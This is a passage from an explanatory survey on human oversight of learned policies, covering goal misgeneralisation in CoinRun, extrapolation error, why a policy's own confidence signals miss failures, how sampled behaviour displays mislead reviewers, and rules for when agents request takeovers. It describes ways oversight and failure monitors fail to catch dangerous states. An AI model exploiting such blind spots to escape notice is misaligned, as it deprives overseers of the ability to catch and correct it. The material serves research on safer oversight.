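Labels from random states gave by far the best results, but nobody can put a car in random traffic situations to collect them. The realistic options are demonstrations, where the expert acts, and corrections, where the agent acts and a judge stops it when it does something unacceptable.

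Demonstrations miss dangerous states because a good player avoids them. The expert in Catcher moves away from bad fruit early, so the recordings don't show the player close to it. The agent approaches all fruit and soon reaches states that no demonstration covers. A careful driver's recordings will have the same gap, with few moments where a pedestrian is close and the car is still at full speed. Corrections work better with a lenient judge because the agent gets near the danger before the judge steps in.

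Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate but the outcome worse. Without a review, the model treated every difference between agent and expert as a possible blind spot, so the agent asked for help early and often. The review correctly marked the early differences as harmless. The FlappyBird agent then stopped asking, flew high and did worse than an agent that never asks. Even with corrections, it earned far less reward than it did by always asking.

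The best realistic data come from corrections, which this reference calls unprompted takeovers, so they depend on a supervisor who already notices the danger. If she doesn't intervene, the method treats the policy's action as acceptable. If she overlooks an ambulance, the method adds a safe label to a description that needed an unacceptable one. If she brakes needlessly, it permanently marks a safe description as a blind spot. The simulated judges made neither mistake, so results with real supervisors would probably be worse.

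### Features that training never made useful

When a policy works from camera images, those images contain the ambulance, the woman and nearly everything else, but the network keeps only the information that helped it earn reward in training.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does in use.

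Trinh and colleagues tested whether the agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained a second agent on the test levels to act as the expert and choose the action whenever the first agent asked. They ran each experiment on 1,000 randomly generated levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking, because any method does better if it asks more.

They began with five signals from the agent's probabilities over actions:

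- the probability of the most likely action
- the probability of the action it actually picked
- the raw score (logit) behind the most likely action
- the raw score behind the action it picked
- the entropy

The thresholds came from values recorded on the training levels. For instance, the agent might ask for help when its highest probability fell in the lowest fifth of those recorded.

All five signals did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. This is probably because training levels ended when the agent reached the coin at the right, so it had no practice at standing by the wall without a coin. It rarely asked at the coin itself because running past it mid-level looked like ordinary running.

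They then tried anomaly detection with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. One version used the raw game images, and the other used the agent's *features*, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The image version barely outperformed the five action signals, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. The feature version did better and asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no detectable connection with the coin.

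Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat asking based on any of the five action signals and did about as well as anomaly detection. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come early, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. Asking based on the action signals was still better than never asking.

To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide at each step which of the two agents should act. One controller received the raw images and the other only the first agent's features. This training gives an upper bound, but it isn't a usable method because developers don't normally have the test conditions in advance. Both controllers far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone.

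| Input to the controller | Asked with the coin present | Asked with the coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that used raw images called the expert only when a coin was present. The one that used features called the expert more often when there was no coin, and its calls clustered near ledges. Many coins in the test levels were on ledges, so having the expert handle ledges worked well without any information about coins.

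Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. The agent didn't need to detect it, because running right was enough. This evidence is indirect and covers only one layer of one kind of agent in one game. Earlier layers might still carry some trace of the coin. But the controller was trained on the test levels themselves and would have done better by using the coin's position, so if the information was in those features, it was at least hard to extract.

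A later, much larger comparison by Danesh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the CoinRun study, suggests that the problem is common. They tested 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 15 of the 19, controllers trained on the test conditions did better when their input included raw observations than when they had only the agent's features or probabilities. The exceptions were mostly environments where the agent's features were already comprehensive.

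A car that learned to brake for crosswalk stripes instead of people could fail in the same way. Its network might never develop a feature for people, so a person would be in the image but missing from everything the network computes from it.

### Values that experience never corrected

A network can also represent the woman accurately and still assign a value of 10 to keeping speed. It produces a value for every action in every state, including combinations that never occurred in training. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

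Suppose a car learns from recordings of careful drivers, who always brake for people. The recordings show what braking leads to, but contain no example of a driver keeping speed towards a person. The network has to estimate the value of doing so, and may put it at 10 because keeping speed was worth about that much everywhere else.

The training rule then spreads the error to earlier states. Each update uses the highest value among the actions available in the next state, even if no one ever tried that action. It therefore uses the mistaken 10, which makes the moments leading up to the woman look safe too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this selection and spread of overestimates as a central difficulty for learning from fixed data.

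Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this can be with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents side by side, with the same algorithm and the same data. The only difference was that one chose the actions that generated the data. The other agent performed far worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps of an expert's behaviour. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

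An agent that keeps practising can correct such errors. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that it takes overvalued actions more often and revises its estimates from the results. In the case of the woman between the parked cars, the agent would have to hit her to correct its estimate. That is harmless in a simulator, but it can only happen there if the designers thought to include pedestrians who step out from between parked cars.

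An agent can forget even a danger it once learned about. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains that as a policy improves, it stops visiting disastrous states. Those states make up a smaller and smaller share of its training data, and the network's value estimates for them drift as it trains on other states. The agent may then return to them. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that this is bad. Larger penalties don't solve the problem, because they have no effect once the examples have left the store of recent experience.

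One remedy is a separate network that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and the program never discards the dangerous ones. When the estimate for a state is high, the agent learns lower values for actions that lead to it. In the Atari game Asteroids, an agent trained this way scored higher and lost fewer lives. Someone must still define what counts as a catastrophe, and the network needs some catastrophes to learn from.

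Through this kind of forgetting, good performance can make a policy's estimates of danger less reliable. This might explain why the near-perfect Pong agent that Grushin and colleagues tested appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations.

### The limit on self-assessment

The first two causes have a consequence that no choice of formula can avoid. Let s₁ be a harmless situation and s₂ a dangerous one, and suppose the agent's representation merges them, so that φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). Any signal computed only from that representation is some function g(φ(s)), and therefore

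g(φ(s₁)) = g(φ(s₂))

When a dangerous situation and a safe one produce the same features in the agent, any warning signal computed from those features is the same for both. This applies to the entropy, the gap between action values, and the output of a failure detector that reads the features, however much data its developers train it on. Any threshold therefore flags both situations or neither. If one in a hundred such moments is dangerous, flagging them all produces 99 false alarms for every real one, and flagging none misses every danger.

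Asking for help at random 10% of the time would catch 10% of the dangerous moments, but it would also mean asking in 10% of the harmless ones. Within a group of situations that the representation merges, no signal based on that representation can trigger a request in a larger share of the dangerous moments than of the harmless ones. Such a signal can do worse than random asking overall if it varies with something irrelevant or comes too late, as the action signals did at CoinRun's far wall.

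The limit depends on what φ includes. If the network's later layers merge two situations that look different in the camera image, a separate detector working from the image can still tell them apart, as the raw-image controller did in CoinRun. A system that remembers earlier frames may separate situations that look identical at one instant. If the ambulance never enters the agent's input, another sensor or a person has to supply the information.

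The limit doesn't apply when the representation is adequate and only the values are wrong. A warning signal is then possible in principle, and a detector of unfamiliar states might provide one. If the developers have examples of failure, they could also train a detector on them.

### Are large robot policies confident when they fail?

Most of the agents discussed so far were small networks trained from scratch on one game or task. Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, which start from a network pretrained on images and text. They then learn from demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Pretraining gives them far more general knowledge, so they should treat fewer distinct situations as the same. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that their internal features often contain information about a coming failure, but that their action probabilities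 do not reliably predict it.

Much of this work uses OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. At each step OpenVLA outputs seven numbers that move the arm and gripper, with a probability for each. If those probabilities revealed failure, they would be lower in failed runs.

On long tasks, a policy's own confidence and uncertainty measures mostly fail to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how often a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Risk scores based on OpenVLA's own confidence got 0.45. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures based on entropy and likelihood. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, was between 0.49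 and 0.53, also about chance.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that average entropy scored 0.47 on long tasks, on the same scale as Godwin's, but 0.85 on shorter tasks that tested spatial relations. They argue that a failing robot's entropy is low for most of the run and rises briefly around the moment things go wrong, so the average hides the rise. Using the highest average over a window of about 70 steps raised the score on long tasks to 0.70. Tuning the window and the weight of each joint movement on runs with known outcomes raised it to 0.84. Using the highest single value did worse than the overall average, because successful runs also have short, harmless spikes.

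Large policies are confident for most of a failed run, but not necessarily throughout. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that OpenVLA's confidence best separated successful from failed runs around the halfway point, and that the difference shrank again towards the end. They point out that the model's probabilities concern its next movement, whereas a supervisor wants to know whether the task will succeed. A robot that has knocked over a bottle and cannot recover may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

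The policy's internal features are more informative. Park and colleagues trained a small detector on OpenVLA's features, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on tasks it was trained on and 0.83 on new ones. With a newer model, π0.5, on a real robot arm, it reached between 0.91 and 0.97. The features therefore contain information that distinguishes these failures from successes, and a trained detector can use it.

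In Godwin's tests, similar detectors scored lower, at 0.61 to 0.64, but he used a different measure and scored runs at fixed points partway through, so the figures aren't directly comparable. He also retrained OpenVLA to be less confident in failing runs. This raised the score for using its own confidence as a detector to 0.74, although the gain over the simplest detector could be due to chance. The retrained model succeeded in an average of 55 out of 100 test runs, down from 58 before retraining.

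These tests are fairly easy for the policies, because the developers had adapted OpenVLA to the same sets of tasks. The detectors also need recorded failures, which *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes can be expensive and unsafe to collect, and may not cover what goes wrong in new conditions. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, the balanced accuracy of Park and colleagues' detector fell from 0.86 on tasks from its training to 0.71 on new tasks.

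## Approving a policy from a sample of its behaviour

The passenger who encounters the woman between the parked cars approved the car's policy earlier, after looking at examples of its behaviour. The argument for taking control at once assumes that those examples taught the passenger enough to judge similar states and to tell which kinds of state the policy does not flag. How reasonable that assumption is depends largely on how the developers picked the examples.

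### Picking ten states out of 10,000

In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical tenth of the 10,000 recorded time steps into ten clusters, to avoid showing ten near-copies of one situation. They then showed the most critical state from each cluster and the policy's behaviour there.

The clustering uses the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's network, which is convenient because that layer already describes each state compactly. But situations that the network doesn't distinguish end up in the same cluster, and the reviewer sees only one of them. If the network responds to crosswalk stripes but not to people, an occupied crosswalk and an empty one would probably share a cluster. The reviewer might then see the car brake for the occupied crosswalk, which looks fine, and never learn that it also brakes for the empty one.

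Keeping only the most critical tenth of states causes a bigger problem. The woman between the parked cars produced a gap of only 0.8 in the policy's learned values, so she could step out a hundred times during the recording and still not appear in the states shown to the reviewer, who would have to notice that something was missing. A longer recording or more clusters wouldn't change this, because the policy's own score determines which states are kept.

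Even a reviewer who notices that none of the ten states shows a pedestrian away from a crosswalk can't conclude much. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the policy doesn't flag such pedestrians. If it does flag them, there might still be only a 30% chance that one appears among the ten states, because the recording may not contain any and other situations may fill the ten places. Seeing none should raise her estimate from 20% to just 26%.

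She would learn far more if she knew what the recording contained. Suppose it included enough such pedestrians that, had the policy flagged them, there was a 90% chance one would have appeared in the display. Her estimate should then rise to 71%. Printing a count of the situations in the recording next to the display could therefore make the display much more informative, although someone would have to label the recording first.

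### What random states would show

Choosing the states at random avoids the dependence on the policy's score. A picture of the car holding its speed towards the woman could then turn up, and the reviewer would see a wrong action instead of having to notice an omission. The difficulty is that dangerous situations are rare. If a kind of state makes up a fraction f of the policy's experience, the chance that at least one appears among n random states is

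1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of experience | Chance of appearing among ten random states | Random states needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 29,956 |

Few people would look carefully at 299 pictures of a car on a road, let alone 29,956. A situation that takes up one time step in 10,000 may not be in the recording at all, and then neither method can show it. Splitting the ten places evenly between critical and random states doesn't help much, because a kind of state that makes up 1% of the recording would have only a 4.9% chance of appearing among the five random states.

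Random sampling can show what the policy has missed, but it usually won't. The critical-states display selects its few states well only when the policy's values reflect the danger.

### Missing states in Pong

Huang and colleagues ran two user studies. The first used Pong, where the critical moments are easy to recognise because the ball has almost reached the player's paddle. They recruited 72 people online and divided them among six conditions, or about a dozen people per condition. They didn't train any policies for this study. Instead, they composed sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each:

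- a correct set
- a set with a critical state missing, in which the paddle has to move up at once
- a set with a needless flag
- a set with a milder needless flag
- a set in which the policy takes a wrong action
- no set at all, only the information that the policy wins 95% of its games

Participants first looked at six moments in the game and said which were critical. They agreed on two. After seeing the policy's set, they rated how much they trusted it, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control at each of the six.

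A wrong action sharply lowered trust, with a significant difference from the correct set on all three ratings (p < 0.0001). Leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower any rating or, unlike the needless flags, even produce a downward trend. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. If the paddle moves correctly for one ball, it can presumably do so for another, and a passenger would reason the same way about pedestrians.

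The takeover choices give slightly more support to the idea that people noticed. Participants who had seen a set with a missing state or a needless flag took control somewhat more often in the two critical moments than those who had seen the correct set, but the p-value was 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The prediction was also more specific than a general increase in takeovers. People who saw the set with the missing state should have taken control when the paddle had to move up, but not in the other critical moment, where they had seen the policy act correctly. A general increase doesn't show that they worked out where the gap was.

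Almost half of the participants who saw the correct set took control needlessly, and they seem to have responded mainly to how dangerous the moment looked. Those who saw a wrong action also distrusted the policy at a moment that was only weakly critical, where they took control significantly more often than the group that saw the correct set (p < 0.01).

The study had about a dozen people per condition, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of missing states. Its results do suggest that any such effect is much smaller than the effect of a visible mistake.

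### Two driving policies

The main study used real trained policies in the highway simulator. Policy A, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once every 700 time steps on average. Policy B, trained for only 3,000, crashed once every 640. Their crash rates were similar, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw how each policy acted in randomly selected states, and the third watched a one-minute recording of each. Everyone then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to take control.

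| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Did the critical-states group take control more from policy B than from A? | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Did either of the other groups? | No significant difference |
| Did the effect of policy quality on takeovers depend on the type of display? | Yes, F(2, 777) = 5.30, p = 0.005 |
| Did the type of display affect takeovers overall? | Yes, F(2, 57) = 5.57, p = 0.006 |
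| Did the effect of policy quality on rated trust depend on the type of display? | Not significantly, F(2, 57) = 2.37, p = 0.1 |
| Did the critical-states group agree more with one policy's critical states? | Yes, with A's, F(1, 19) = 7.92, p = 0.01 |

This is good evidence that the display helped people tell a better policy from a worse one, at least in their choices about taking control. Their trust ratings also tended to favour A, but not significantly.

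Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen critical states were less likely to take control of either policy than people in the other two groups, including those who had seen random states. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, which is reasonable for policy A. But policy B was known to fail in two of the seven situations, and the critical-states group was less likely to take control of it even though they correctly ranked it as the worse policy. The result combines all seven situations, so it may not hold for the two where B fails.

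The study also provides little evidence about how people react to missing states. The obvious flaws in B's display were two needless flags. The display's critical states also showed simpler traffic on average, so an attentive participant might have inferred that the policy didn't flag harder situations. But the study couldn't separate a reaction to those absent situations from a reaction to the needless flags. Only the hand-made Pong sets tested missing states on their own.

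### Why people overlook what a list leaves out

Psychologists have studied this kind of omission since the 1970s. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches removed.

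Anyone who fully accounted for the removed branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The figures below come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the removed branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
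| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The second group of students saw a tree without the battery branch. People who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of all failures to the battery, and the second group assigned most of that share to the branches they could still see.

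With the same three branches missing, the students moved 16% of the missing share to "other", and the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but these figures suggest they did a little better than that. Expertise may therefore help, though the samples were small and the mechanics still missed more than half of that share.

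A second study replicated the findings and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures were less likely overall. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make the whole system seem safer, which might partly explain why the critical-states group in the driving study was less inclined to take control.

These participants had help that a display of ten critical states doesn't give someone reviewing a policy. Their instructions warned that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything, and the tree had a branch for whatever was missing. But estimating percentages is an unusual task, and a person deciding whether to ride in a car might think harder about what could go wrong.

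Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect:

- *Availability*: causes that aren't on the page are less likely to come to mind.
- *Ambiguity*: people file a missing cause under a branch that is still there, because it is unclear where it belongs.
- *Credibility*: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They found that availability was the main cause and that ambiguity added to it. Credibility explained none of the effect. If the same holds for policies, telling reviewers not to trust the display would achieve little, because misplaced trust in its designers isn't the main problem. Ambiguity fits the example of the woman between the parked cars especially well. A reviewer who does think of her may classify her as a pedestrian, see that the display includes a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and assume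 that it covers her too.

Consumer researchers have found similar behaviour, which they call *omission neglect*. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, reports three experiments on why judgements based on limited information tend to be more extreme and confident than they should be. In a preregistered study of 1,261 people, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher gave some participants all the relevant information about a hypothetical scenario and others only about half (*The illusion of information adequacy*, 2024). Those with half tended to assume that it was enough.

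Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) explain in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that even people who realise something is missing often fill the gap with an inference, which makes them more confident. A reviewer might notice that no picture shows a pedestrian between parked cars, infer from the crosswalk picture that the car would brake, and feel that she had checked this case.

According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, alerting people that something important may be missing is an effective remedy, but someone has to take the trouble to do it. The general warning in the fault-tree instructions clearly wasn't enough. A specific prompt, such as "think about pedestrians who aren't on a crosswalk", would probably work better, but a developer who knows enough to write it could instead show the reviewer what the car does in that situation.

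### Does approval carry over to new situations?

A reviewer can also misjudge a policy when the display contains no errors. Frost and colleagues tested this with their agent, which started in one room of a four-room building in training and in a different room in use. It usually succeeded from the training room but usually failed from the new one.

Participants watched ten recordings of the agent and then saw it in the unfamiliar room. In the first task, they picked which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the two wrong videos always showed success, and the other showed a visibly different kind of failure. In the second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting points in all four rooms.

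| Recordings shown | Picked the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Containing the states with the lowest entropy | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give a score of 33% in the first task. People who had seen random or critical states did much worse than that, so the examples misled them. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere, which would lead them to pick the successful video. Each condition had only ten people, but scores of 4% and 15% are hard to explain by chance.

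Frost and colleagues propose the *counterfactual* recordings as the remedy. They pause the policy at a random point, let a second policy steer the agent somewhere it wouldn't normally go, and then hand control back to the first. The viewer sees what the first policy does from there. In the first task, people did significantly better with these recordings than with the other two displays, but still only about as well as if they had guessed.

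In the second task, the differences between the displays were not significant. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, better than any group did.

The experiment also favoured the method, because Frost and colleagues wrote the steering policy by hand so that it covered the whole building evenly. The method can only reach states that the training environment allows, so it can't show the woman between the parked cars if the simulator never puts pedestrians there. If she appears in only one of thousands of reachable situations, ten recordings will probably leave her out.

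People might use the examples they have seen to predict behaviour in new situations in at least two ways. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) models one kind of viewer with imitation learning, which copies actions from the examples, and another with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the agent's goal. Its human participants predicted actions in states that their summary hadn't shown. Both approaches wrongly predict that the car will brake for the woman, because the most similar example is a pedestrian on a crosswalk, for whom the car braked, and the most natural guess about the car's goal is that it avoids hitting people.

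### Making the failure visible

The Pong participants reacted strongly to a wrong action but hardly at all to a missing state. A display would therefore be more useful if it made the omission visible as a mistake, by showing the car holding its speed as it approaches the woman. Something other than the policy's own criticality score has to select that scene.

Many policy summaries don't meet this condition. HIGHLIGHTS shows short videos instead of single states, but it also picks them by the agent's action values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its original user study, in which viewers correctly judged the relative performance of three agents with different amounts of training. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that this can fail when two agents rate the same states as important and act alike in them, because their summaries look similar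 even if one agent is much worse elsewhere.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* selects states without using action values. It picks those that many of the policy's likely routes pass through, such as the doorways between rooms. In a study with 32 usable responses, people could tell whether a Pac-Man agent was hunting the ghost or eating food more accurately from these states than from a display based on decision-tree rules (p = 0.01). Wrong action values wouldn't cause this method to miss a state. But few of the policy's likely routes pass through a rare emergency, so the method would probably leave out the woman as well.

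*I Don't Think So* proposes showing the states where two policies disagree. If a second policy brakes for the woman and the first doesn't, the scene becomes a candidate for the display even though the first policy does not rate it as important. This only works if the policies have different weaknesses, since two policies trained on the same streets might both hold their speed.

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent in a simple grid game over five rounds and decided after each round whether to adopt an updated policy. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, although the researchers had told them beforehand that an update could make the agent worse.

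One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most. Other groups saw them on a random board, on the board they had just given feedback on, or not at all. Seeing the board with the largest difference made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had done harm. The scores came from the rules of the game (4 points for a blue ball, minus 3 for stepping in lava), not from the agent's own estimates. A driving simulator that counts collisions could find the scene with the woman in the same way, as long as its designers had included pedestrians like her.

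Another approach is to alter a scene until the policy acts differently. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders without seeing its own ship's position. When non-experts looked at altered game scenes in which the agent would have chosen another action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

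This is the most encouraging result of the group because the agent lacked information, like a car that can't detect ambulances. The altered scenes probably helped by showing which changes affected the agent's behaviour. The car in the crosswalk example would brake if stripes were added to an empty street, but not if a person were added. A few such pairs could show a reviewer that the car responds to stripes rather than people, even if the reviewer had never thought of a pedestrian between parked cars.

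Reviewers can also choose the scenes themselves. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, had 24 people learn how three simulated robots behaved, with 25 examples for each. Depending on the condition, the examples were chosen by an algorithm, by the participant, or by a mix of the two. Participants scored higher at predicting the robots' actions with the mix than with the algorithm alone, for example 90% against 68% for a recycling robot. But the overall effect on people's understanding of the policies was not significant (p = 0.17).

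Participants liked having the choice, and 92% rated their own examples as important to their learning. Several said it was useful to test edge cases. A reviewer with such a tool could put a pedestrian between two parked cars and see that the moving car does not slow down, but she would first have to think of testing that case. Qian and Unhelkar acknowledge that people may not know what they don't know.

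Testing the reviewer could reveal a false belief that she has no reason to question. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons in which people watch demonstrations, take tests, and see more demonstrations when they answer incorrectly. If reviewers were asked what the car would do about the woman, most would presumably say it would brake, and the next demonstration would correct them. This again depends on someone else having thought to include the question.

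Written summaries can cover much more behaviour than ten pictures. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had a language model summarise them. Some of the summaries mentioned weaknesses, such as trouble with closely spaced obstacles. They generated ten summaries and chose one of middling similarity to the rest, to balance general statements with specific details. This process could easily omit a single odd event in one episode.

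A study of 192 people compared these text summaries, written by a language model, with HIGHLIGHTS videos. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text, but it didn't significantly improve their ability to identify which agent a summary described. On one of the three questions, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Some participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, but those explanations were guesses, because the language model had only a log of what the agent observed and did. A reviewer who reads that a car "brakes to protect pedestrians" would be worse off than one who has only seen it brake.

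Nobody yet knows which of these methods is best at revealing a hidden fault. Many user studies measure something else. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for instance, found that its summaries helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate. Rachum and colleagues note that the studies that ask people to find flaws don't compare methods on a common set of faults. They plan a benchmark to do this, in which a language model acts as a programmer and uses each method to diagnose and repair broken agents. The score is how well the repaired agent performs, and every method has to beat a baseline with no explanations. One planned fault is a cooling controller that trained on summer weather and then has to run in winter, a failure that no selection from its summer recordings would show.

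## When the machine asks for help

A passenger who approved a car without thinking of pedestrians between parked cars may still be able to step in on the road if the car requests a takeover. The software computes a score at every step and calls for a person when the score crosses a threshold. The rules differ mostly in what the score measures, which might be disagreement between several copies of the policy, the chance that a person would intervene, progress on the task, or patterns in the policy's internal features that tend to precede failure.

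Many of these rules come from interactive imitation learning, in which a robot practises, a person sometimes takes over, and the training program adds the person's actions to the demonstrations. Researchers in this field usually judge a rule by how well the policy performs after the extra training. A rule can score well because it gathers useful demonstrations and still give no warning before an accident.

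### Doubt, novelty and a budget of requests

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained an ensemble of networks on an expert's actions. At each step the robot follows the ensemble's average action only if two conditions hold:

‖average ensemble action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ

variance of the ensemble's actions ≤ χ

The first quantity is called discrepancy and the second is called doubt. Computing discrepancy requires the expert's action at that moment, so it can't trigger a request for help when the person in the car isn't driving. Doubt can be computed from the networks alone.

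The case for using doubt as a danger signal assumes that experts avoid danger, so states unlike those in their demonstrations are more likely to be close to a failure. That is plausible for a robot near a wall. But drivers pass rows of parked cars every day, and networks that all learned from the same streets could easily agree on keeping speed when the woman steps out. They might also disagree in an unfamiliar car park where there is no danger.

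ThriftyDAgger, the method of Hoque and colleagues, adds an estimate of risk to catch familiar situations that leave little room for error. The supervisor specifies the share of time steps in which she is willing to help, say 1%, and the program sets thresholds for novelty and risk so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited lie above each one. The robot requests a takeover when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its own action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median for visited states. This stricter condition keeps control from switching too often.

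Both scores were useful in a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder. With a person available to help, the full method succeeded in all 20 test runs, compared with 18 without the risk score and 12 without the novelty score.

A budget makes the supervisor's workload predictable by fixing the number of requests regardless of how many dangers there are. The top 1% of scores produce requests even when nothing on a route is dangerous, and if 5% of moments are dangerous, most of them fall below the thresholds and produce no request.

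### Learning when a person would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou propose the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which learns from interventions when to ask for help. AIM trains a network Q(s, a) to score how likely the expert is to intervene if the agent takes action a in state s. This "proxy Q-function" has the form of an action value but predicts interventions instead of reward.

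The method works as follows:

1. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over where necessary. The program stores the expert's actions and the agent's own steps separately.
2. For each state in which the expert acted, the program sets a target of −1 for the expert's action a_h. It sets a target of +1 for the agent's current action a_r if the two actions differ by more than ε.
3. A second training objective carries high scores back to the states that lead up to an intervention, so that a request can come before the mistake.
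4. The agent then drives by itself and requests help whenever its score exceeds a threshold β. The expert keeps control until the two actions differ by no more than ε.
5. The program retrains the policy on the expert's actions, updates the network and recalculates β.

The loss for step 2 is

J_AIM = mean of [Q(s, a_h) + 1]² + mean of f · [Q(s, a_r) − 1]²

where f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learned to act like the expert in some state, f becomes 0 there. The target of +1 disappears and the score tends to fall. The loss for step 3 is

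J_TD = mean of [Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]²

which has the same form as the ordinary update for action values, but with no reward term. The program minimises the sum of the two losses. Without the second one, the trained agent's success rate on test drives fell from 82% to 57%.

The program computes both thresholds from data. It sets β so that 5% of the scores for the agent's recorded states exceed it, and sets ε to the average squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions.

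The older rules can miss danger, as in one example from the driving simulator MetaDrive. A car in front of a novice agent suddenly swerved right, and the expert judged that the agent needed help, but the ensemble's uncertainty gave no warning of the safety violation. Later in training, the same signal triggered a request for help on a curve the agent could already handle. Cai and colleagues chose these moments as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either error occurs.

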